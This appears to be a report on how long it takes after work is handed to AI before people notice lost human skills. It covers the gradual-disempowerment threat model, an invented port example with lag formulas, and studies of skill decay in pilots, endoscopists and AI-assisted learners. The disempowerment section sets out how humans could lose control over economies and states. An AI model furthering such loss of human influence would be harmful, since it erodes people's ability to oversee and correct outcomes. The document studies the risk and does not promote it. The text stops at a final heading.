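# Time lags between delegating work to AI and observable loss of human capacity

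## The delays between handing over a task and noticing a lost ability

People who hand a task to a machine practise it less, and over time they may get worse at it or become unable to do it at all. This decline can go unnoticed because the machine keeps producing the work, and the results don't show how well people could do it themselves. Several delays therefore separate the handover from the point when those in charge accept that an ability has gone. For work now given to AI systems, the length of those delays determines whether people discover a loss while they can still repair it.

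Here, "capacity" means what a person, workforce, organisation or public can do or decide without the AI system. "Unassisted performance" means performance with the AI tool switched off.

### The argument that slow harms leave time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe from AI than the sudden loss of control that most writing on the subject pictures. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output and pay for labour around 60%, so an economy that ruined its people would run short of customers and workers.

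AI that does the work, and increasingly makes the decisions, removes employers' and governments' need for people. A strike has little force once the employer can run the plant without the strikers. A state that draws its taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, so all firms face pressure to give it up, including those that see where this leads. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. Eventually humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". None of this requires AI that schemes or a sudden jump in its abilities. Gradual disempowerment remains a hypothesis, based on reasoning about incentives rather than on a measured decline.

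The common reply that slow harms leave time to notice and correct them depends on people noticing early enough. Kulveit and colleagues consider this reply and answer "not necessarily", mainly because people who want to use the state to protect their economic position will find that economic pressure has already reached the state. That argument is about correction, which is a separate dispute. On noticing, they say more briefly that humans might grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, with the prosperity masking the shift.

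A slow loss of ability gives people more chances to notice it before it is complete, but it is also harder to detect. Suppose scores on a yearly skill test vary by three points either way by chance. A ten-point drop would stand out at the next test, whereas a decline of one point a year could pass for noise for several years. A slow decline therefore allows more time to respond, but some of that time passes before anyone notices the loss. Working out how much time remains requires an estimate of the actual delays.

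### What people can lose

Individual skill is what one person can do unaided, such as translating without software or reading a medical scan without a machine's marks on it. Organisational ability is what a firm or agency can get done, which depends on skilled staff, but also on people who keep its routines running and can interpret its files. Organisational forgetting is the decline in that ability as staff leave, routines lapse and no one can interpret the records. It can happen even when every remaining employee is as skilled as before.

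The capacity that Kulveit and colleagues focus on most, citizens' influence on decisions, is hardly a skill. A public could keep all its abilities and still lose influence because nobody in power depended on its work any longer. Influence is also the hardest capacity to test, because a country has no equivalent of a hospital switching off a diagnostic tool for an afternoon to see how its doctors manage.

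Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire one because the tool did the practice work from the start. A before-and-after test can detect deskilling but not never-skilling, because a trainee who never learned the skill has no higher earlier score. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing today's trainees with people who trained before the tool arrived, and those people retire. As they leave and people who trained with the tool replace them, the workforce's average skill can fall a long way without any single worker getting worse, a process called cohort replacement.

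People may begin to lose an ability before they hand over the task. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and individuals have less reason to pay for learning a task once they expect machines to take it over.

### Seven quantities and two tests

The letters and tests in the table below were devised for this report. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor the statistical agencies use them. The last column describes an invented example, which is explained under the table.

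| Symbol | Name | What it covers | Invented port |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss time | From the delegation date until capacity has fallen by a stated amount | 3 years |
| B | Hidden time | From that fall until someone measures it | 4 years |
| C | Recognition time | From the measurement until those who can act have seen and accepted it | 1 year |
| D | Detection lag | A + B + C | 8 years |
| R | Rebuilding time | From the decision to restore the capacity until it is back | 5 years |
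| S | Last workable start | From the delegation date until it is too late to begin rebuilding with success | 11 years |
| N | Date of need | From the delegation date until people need the capacity without the tool | 12 years |

Rebuilding can begin in time if D ≤ S and finish in time if D + R ≤ N. Both conditions assume that people decide to rebuild as soon as they recognize the loss, and any hesitation adds to D.

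In the invented case, a port authority buys software that plans how containers are loaded onto ships, and from January 2027 the software draws up most of the plans. By January 2030 the human planners would make a third more errors without the software than they used to. This increase is the "stated amount", but nobody knows about it until January 2034, when an exercise with the system switched off reveals it. The board accepts the finding in January 2035. The last planners who learned the work by hand and could teach it retire in January 2038, so the port passes the test for beginning by three years.

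Training a new team then takes five years, until January 2040, but the software contract ends in January 2039 and the supplier is leaving the business. D + R is 13 years and N is 12, so the port fails the test for finishing in time and spends a year unable to plan its own ships properly. Holding the exercise one year earlier would have closed the gap, even though the planners would have lost their skills just as fast.

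A contract seldom sets the date when the ability will be needed. More often, the need arises from an outage or an attack, so N is random. If the need has the same probability p of arising each year, the probability that it arises before the ability is rebuilt is 1 − (1 − p)^(D + R). With p = 5% and D + R = 13 years, that is about 49%. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that risk.

The situation is worse if nobody ever tests the ability, because the emergency is then the first measurement. D is at least as long as N in that case, so the port could not finish in time however quickly it trained people.

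For citizens' influence, the last workable start, S, is the hardest quantity to pin down, because the public would need some influence to win back the rest. Any date for S here is an assumption about politics. Some of the other quantities are less certain than others, and adding them together does not cancel out the uncertainty. If an experiment puts A at three months but B is a guess of five years, D is also a guess because it depends on B.

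### Which day counts as the delegation date

A, D, S and N all start at the delegation date, but tasks are rarely handed over in a single day. The date can be defined in at least four ways: the day the tool became available (January 2025 in the port example), the day it was first used (January 2026), the day AI began to handle most cases (January 2027), or the day of the last unaided case (January 2029).

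As long as every event has a known calendar date, the rule for when to start counting changes the figures but not the outcome. The board accepts the finding in January 2035 under every rule. D is ten, nine, eight or six years under the four rules, and S and N change by the same amount, so both tests give the same results. The rule does affect comparisons between cases, because a lag of ten years at one port and six at another may be the same lag counted from different days.

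The verdict itself starts to vary when A comes from outside the organisation, as it usually will, since few organisations have measured their own people. Suppose the port borrows the figure of three years from a study of planners in another country and counts it from each of the four dates in turn. B, C and R stay the same, as do the retirements in January 2038 and the end of the contract in January 2039. All dates in the table fall in January.

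| Rule | Delegation date | Loss | Board accepts | Capacity back | Begins in time? | Finishes in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First availability | 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | Yes | Yes |
| First use | 2026 | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 | Yes | Yes, just |
| Most cases by AI | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Yes | No, a year late |
| Last unaided case | 2029 | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 | Yes | No, three years late |

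The early rules give the more favorable answer because, with B held fixed, an earlier loss sets off an earlier alarm. The port should borrow the foreign study's rule for when to start counting along with its three-year figure. If the study followed planners who had stopped all work by hand, its three years run from the last unaided case, and the port should count from 2029. If the planners had only begun to use the software, the port should count from 2026.

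Google's programmers show how these dates can differ in practice. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 50% by fall 2025 and at 75% in the company's statement of April 2026, with human developers reviewing the AI's code. If delegation is dated from when AI handles most cases, it happened in about fall 2025. First use came some time before October 2024, so a lag counted from first use is longer by a year or more. The last unaided case may already have passed, since Pichai later in 2026 called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI by then deeply influenced every part of the code Google touched, according to the Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at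 Google*.

These are the company's own figures, and they count code, which is a poor measure of how much practice engineers get. A share of 75% could mean that every engineer still writes one line in four, or that a quarter of the engineers write everything by hand and the rest write nothing, in which case the skill of the rest would presumably fade sooner. Reviewing code is also a kind of practice, but it exercises reading more than writing.

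The obvious source for the economy as a whole is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question at first covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The share of firms answering yes to that version rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington. In November 2025 the survey began to ask about AI "in any business function", according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new question also covered uses such as drafting emails, and the first result was 17.3%. The share had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to a table that the consultancy Kent Applied compiled for *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

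If the delegation date is the day when 15% of American firms were using AI, neither series contains it, because the old one stopped below 15% and the new one started above it. The old series rose by about 0.27 percentage points a month and the new one by about 0.7. Extrapolating the new series backwards at those two rates puts the date anywhere between March and August 2025, a five-month spread caused by a change of wording.

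The wording changed again in the collection that began on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share answering yes barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%, but the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

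The survey also asks about firms' plans for the next six months, which have predicted AI adoption rather well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). Plans for the first half of 2026 pointed to a little over 20%, and Kent Applied's table shows 21.7% at the end of June. Firms' plans therefore give some advance warning of first use, at least.

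Firms differ greatly in size, so estimates of skill loss across a workforce need AI adoption figures weighted by employment. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, finds that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore gives an earlier date for any given level of use. However, the 32% includes everyone employed at a firm that uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves.

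Firms can use AI without handing much work over to it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, under 4% of a forty-hour week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Their use may not be typical of their staff's. If delegation is dated from first use, most of these firms have already delegated, but if it is dated from when AI handles most cases, the executives' own work is far from that point. Estimating the later date requires the share of cases AI handles for each task, which the Census series does not collect.

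## How fast people lose a skill they stop practising

Psychologists have studied the loss of unused skills for more than a century, usually by training people on a task, testing them at the end of training, and testing them again after a period without practice. They measure time from the last practice session, so a loss time (A) taken from this research starts at the last unaided case. The figures are for complete disuse and probably overstate how fast skill fades in people who still do part of the work themselves.

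### The first large estimate

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Typing and piano playing don't share a scale, so they converted every result into an effect size, d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A d of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation. After a fall of that size, someone who was in the middle of the group at the end of training would rank at about the 16th percentile of the original scores.

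In the main result, loss grew from d = −0.01 just after training to −1.4 after more than a year without practice. At −1.4, the average person scores below about 92% of the group's original scores. Arthur and colleagues write that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but this misreads d, which gives a person's position relative to the spread of scores, not the percentage of performance retained.

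The detailed results are also less orderly than the headline result. After 11 outliers were dropped, d was +0.02 within a day of training, −1.01 after one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.27 after more than a year. No single skill could fade that much in a week and then partly come back by itself, but the studies used different tasks. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and 88% of all results came from laboratories.

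*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, applies the same kind of analysis only to skills that involve physical movement, using studies from 1998 or earlier. Accuracy on those skills fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week. Tatel suspects that the much larger early loss in the 1998 figures came partly from experiments in which people memorised nonsense syllables, which few would expect to last as long as a working skill.

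### Monthly rates and half-lives

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats time without practice as a continuous number of months and finds that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. For scores that combine the two, most of them from medical and dental tasks, the half-life is about 11 months.

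Tatel's dissertation, which uses nearly the same set of results, shows where the half-lives come from. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average and speed by 1.89. The lines that best describe the later losses, with t in months, are approximately:

- Accuracy lost = 0.25 + 0.078t
- Speed lost = 0.14 + 0.063t

The monthly rate alone understates the loss of accuracy because it leaves out the line's constant term. After three months, a rate of 0.08 a month gives a loss of 0.24, while the full line gives 0.48. On the full line, the loss reaches half the training gain (0.745) after a little over six months.

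An alternative to a straight line is exponential decay, where people lose the same share of their remaining skill in each period. The share of the original skill left after t months is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. The table compares Tatel's straight lines with exponential curves drawn through the published half-lives. These curves are illustrative and were not fitted to the data.

| Months without practice | Accuracy gain lost, straight line | Accuracy gain lost, exponential | Speed gain lost, straight line | Speed gain lost, exponential |
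|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| 12 | 80% | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| 24 | 100% | 92% | 88% | 72% |

The straight line and the exponential curve are close near the half-life, because both have to pass through that point, and they separate afterwards. At 24 months, 12% of the speed gain remains with the straight line, compared with 28% with the exponential curve.

How much the choice of shape affects A depends on the stated loss. If the loss is half the training gain, the choice makes almost no difference. If it is 80% of the gain, A for accuracy is 12 months on the line and 15 on the curve, and A for speed is 22 months on the line and 30 on the curve.

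The straight line can't hold indefinitely. For accuracy, it predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations at 24 months, but people gained only 1.49 in training, so they would end up worse than before they started. That is why the table stops at 100%. The immediate drop of 0.25 also suggests fast early forgetting, which a straight line can't represent. Tatel tested curves, which fitted the accuracy data better, but rejected them as implausible because they implied that skill recovers without practice at some gap lengths, and kept the line.

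### How firm the rates are

This research includes few long gaps. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main dataset, 218 were shorter than a week, 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year, so there is far more evidence for the three-month figures than for the 24-month ones. Tatel also excluded two gaps, of five and ten years, from the calculation because such extreme values would have distorted the slope.

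Skill loss varies more with the task than with the length of the gap. Gap length accounts for about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% between speed results. At 12 months the trend line predicts an accuracy loss of 1.18 standard deviations, but results vary so much that the loss for any one task could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.5. The average is therefore fairly precise, but a manager who uses it to estimate the loss for a particular job is making a very rough guess.

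Publication may also have affected the estimated monthly rate of loss. Accuracy fell faster in published studies than in theses, technical reports and other unpublished work, by 0.09 standard deviations a month, which is as large as the average rate. Tatel doubts that this biased the results much, partly because the unpublished studies found larger losses overall, but the difference makes the monthly rate less certain than its narrow margin of error (0.06 to 0.10) suggests.

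Another bias has the opposite effect, making the loss look smaller than it is. Tests after a long gap often include several attempts, and people start to relearn the task during the test. If someone misses the first golf putt badly and then sinks the next nine, the average hides how poor the first one was. Tatel used the first attempt where possible, but many researchers reported only an average. In 122 results, people performed better after more than a week away than at the end of training, which is hard to explain by disuse.

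*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports on 150 people who learned air traffic control simulations and search tasks and were tested again a month later. How much skill they appeared to lose depended on how the researchers measured and analysed it, especially where people relearned during the test. An emergency may allow only one attempt, so performance on that attempt could decline sooner than the averages indicate.

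People can also trade speed for accuracy. A nurse who feels unsure after months away might work more slowly but make no extra errors, so an error count alone would show no loss. Among studies that measured both, losses of speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16). Estimates of A should therefore specify whether they refer to speed or accuracy, and someone planning for emergencies will probably need both.

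### What speeds up or slows down the loss

Occasional practice is probably the most useful influence researchers have examined, because an employer can arrange it. In about a tenth of Tatel's accuracy results, people had some chance to use the skill during the gap, for example in an earlier test, a simulator session or a hospital rotation. Their accuracy fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month.

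If people with no practice lose 0.08 a month, some practice would cut the loss to 0.02, and people would take about two years to lose half their training gain instead of six and a half months. The margin of error is wide, however. The benefit could be as small as 0.02 a month, which would extend that time only to about eight months, or large enough to stop the decline altogether. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

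These results don't show how much practice is enough. They also can't distinguish a person who does a real case every month from one who took a single test halfway through, which is the difference that matters for someone handing work to AI.

The rate also depends on the task. Accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, so the overall average may overstate the loss in actual jobs. Tatel found no convincing differences between medical, military and sporting skills. Skill at complex tasks declined somewhat less than skill at simple ones, possibly because learning complex tasks takes more attention. However, the real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, so the data can't separate the effect of setting from that of complexity.

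Trainers often recommend overlearning, which means practising beyond the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without error, five more would be 50% overlearning. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier research in which extra practice reduced later skill loss, including a 1982 experiment on taking apart and reassembling a machine gun. Their own analysis found only small differences between levels of overlearning. However, only 30 of its 178 results included the amount, and the amounts varied little, so the evidence for overlearning comes mainly from the earlier studies.

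Arthur and colleagues also found much larger losses when the later test took place in different conditions from the training (−2.07) than when conditions were similar (−0.94). Only four results came from tests in different conditions, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Similarly, a worker who has only ever done a job with an AI tool may struggle when tested without it partly because the setting is unfamiliar.

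### Thinking skills and long-serving experts

The newer meta-analysis covers only skills that include a physical movement. Under Tatel's definition, inserting a breathing tube counts but reciting the steps doesn't. Much of the work that people now hand to AI, such as translation, legal drafting or planning how to load a ship, depends little on movement, so applying the half-lives of 6.5 and 13 months to it means assuming that those skills fade at the same rates.

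Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of −1.15 for cognitive tasks, which mainly involve mental operations and decisions, and −0.75 for physical ones. This suggests that thinking skills fade faster, but the averages combine gaps in practice of a day with gaps of a year, so they don't provide a monthly rate.

These studies are also hard to apply to experienced professionals, such as a surgeon with 20 years of practice, because they measure loss from the end of a training course, often a short one. Tatel checked whether the type of participant changed the rate of loss but learned little.

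Veterans may have further to decline before they reach the minimum safe standard. If they lose accuracy at the same rate as recent trainees, someone who starts half a standard deviation above that standard would reach it in about three months, while someone who starts two standard deviations above it would take about 22 months. Veterans could lose accuracy faster or slower than trainees, though their years of practice involve a lot of overlearning, which might slow the loss.

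Airline pilots provide some direct evidence on experts. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up surprisingly well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues see the influence of such research in today's licensing rules, which let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments.

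Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, including 623 in the previous year, and had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and related aids all switched off. When the pilots flew that way during the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four of 48 on autopilot. They strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one on autopilot. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate loss of skill.

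During the missed approach, pilots controlled speed worst when they steered by hand, following the automation's steering instructions, and left engine thrust to the automation. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds this way, but only two of 32 when they controlled everything manually. Confusion about what the automation was doing seems a more likely cause than weak hand-flying, which can't explain why pilots did better under full manual control.

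The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally follows the route and had them use radio beacons, which none of them still practised with. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

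The researchers then disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 12 followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 kept flying until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults in training did no better than the rest.

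Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots can preserve their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does, and that those who leave it to run by itself lose those skills. That may be right, but easily distracted pilots would also navigate worse even if they had lost no skill.

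The study doesn't provide a value for A, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers and no comparison group that had never relied on automation. All 16 pilots recalled considerable training with radio beacons, so forgetting is the most likely explanation for their navigation errors, but the size and speed of the decline are unknown. Someone estimating A for an expert's judgement could use the four months from the 1971 experiment or the half-lives from the motor-skill research, but either would be an assumption and should be labelled as one in the final sum.

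## What studies of AI users show about lost and unlearned skills

People who work with AI rarely stop practising altogether, so tests of AI users with the tool switched off are a better guide to their loss time (A) than decay rates for complete disuse. A low score can reflect deskilling or never-skilling, though strictly only deskilling has a loss time. Some people may also score low because they try less hard in the minutes after the help disappears, and that drop in effort might be over by the next morning.

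### The Polish colonoscopy study

The main evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the camera's video.

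*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced this software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software then ran only on randomly chosen days. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors got used to the software. They then compared unaided examinations from roughly the next three months with those from the three months before the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

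Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did. If the software caused the fall, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months of first using it.

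That would be remarkably fast, because these doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software. In the research on complete disuse, people fresh from training took about six and a half months to lose half of their gain in accuracy. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to spot a growth in one winter while still practising. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. That would be a drop in effort, which might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

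The patients may also have changed, rather than the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later unaided group were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. That group also had a higher proportion of men, which should have raised the detection rate. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, but the researchers could adjust only for what the records contained, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible explanation.

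The results with the software switched on also suggest that the patients differed. In those examinations the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), fewer than the 28.4% they found without it in the autumn. If introducing AI caused that drop, it made detection worse even while the software was running. This could happen if the doctors' attention slipped whether or not the software was on, but a simpler explanation is that the winter's patients had fewer adenomas to find. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

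The fall was very uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest before AI, as would happen if an ordinary winter had followed an unusually good autumn.

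The average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, so it doesn't contradict the main result. This drop was not statistically significant, but the count varies a lot between patients, which makes a change harder to establish. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the doctors did get worse, it seems to have been mainly at finding the less dangerous growths.

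The observation period ended on 9 March 2022. The researchers collected the records between April and October of that year, and the article appeared online on 12 August 2025. The fall took about three months and became public about three years and five months after the observation period ended.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its endoscopy units had detection software, and doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with the software and half without, after matching the two groups on recorded characteristics.

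The study tracked each group of doctors with a running total of successes and failures, which drifts up or down when performance changes. Over the three years, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those below 25% stayed level.

Three years is a much better test than three months, and one unusual winter can't account for the result. The study has weaknesses of its own, however. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the findings but notes that they come from a single centre, that no beginners took part, and that developers of the software were on the research team. (The editorial also suggests that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were highly experienced.)

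The matching also makes patients examined with the software resemble those examined without it, whereas deskilling is a change over time. If the patients of 2023 had more adenomas than those of 2021, the difference could hide a decline in skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found another problem in the Japanese data. The doctors detected more large adenomas and more cancers without the software than with it. Henry and East suggest the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team points out that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the aided group. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need software to see them. The team thinks unrecorded differences between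 the patients are a more likely cause. That is plausible, but it also weakens the study's main result, because matching that left one group with about twice as many cancers may have missed other differences too.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 comes closer to the test needed for A, because its doctors stopped using the software completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

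The measure was the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The apparent rise among the inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappears after adjustment for which doctors did most of the later examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

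The margin of error for the experienced doctors' result runs from roughly 23% (a fall) to 31% (a rise). That narrowly rules out a drop as large as the Polish one, but the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of up to five points. Its measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If AI users mainly stop noticing small growths, the trial would miss much of the loss that the Polish study would detect.

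For the inexperienced doctors, steady scores aren't entirely reassuring. Their final unaided examinations took place an average of 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might expect to improve in that time. They may have stayed level because they had little left to learn, or because AI took over practice that would have made them better. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

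The Norwegian trial deserves the most weight on deskilling because it compared doctors with themselves and recorded their work as it happened. Given its results and the Japanese ones, experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to lose skill permanently within three months. Three months is better treated as a pessimistic value of A than as the expected one.

These results don't easily extend to jobs that AI takes over completely. Doctors who use detection software still hold the instrument and look at the screen, so they get some practice even during assisted examinations. In Poland and Japan, doctors also kept doing about half of their examinations without the software. They would lose that unassisted practice in a hospital that used the software in every room.

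### Learners who use AI from the start

Evidence of never-skilling comes mostly from experiments that randomly assign some learners to use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment in high-school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse on their own. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage.

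The students in the mathematics experiment may have learned less, rather than forgotten what they knew. A student who copies answers gets less practice, and so may finish the course knowing less than a classmate who worked through the same problems. That gap is a difference in learning, so it would be misleading to divide it by the length of the course and call the result a rate of decay.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a similar trial that they ran at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 working programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

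The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them themselves. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

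Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by pattern of use. Those who relied on AI to write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked about the underlying concepts, or had the AI explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious or capable programmers who asked better questions.

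The trial also measured learning over a short period. Someone who understood little of Trio after half an hour might catch up during a second project, or might keep relying on the assistant and fall further behind. The programmers already knew Python, and nothing in the trial suggests they got worse at it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any limit on AI use. Yao checked which users appeared in two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside their own practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it in place of practice don't. Users chose their own approach, so talent or ambition could explain part of the difference. The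 study is still a useful warning about judging skill by finished work, because two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted code and differ greatly in what they can do alone.

AI can also teach people things they retain. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service staff who had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved by 15% on average, according to Shen and Tamkin's summary. When it went down, staff who had worked with it kept what they had learned. Outages are a good test of unassisted performance because nobody can prepare for them, but they usually end too soon to show whether the learning lasts for months.

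Customer-service staff may have learned more than many of the programmers because they repeatedly saw suggested replies and could pick up what worked. But the benefit doesn't always last. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better emails and posts with AI but did no better on later tasks alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. In both cases people performed better with AI without acquiring the skill themselves, so the loss of that improvement isn't deskilling and gives no value for A.

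### Why a ten-minute effect is not a decay rate

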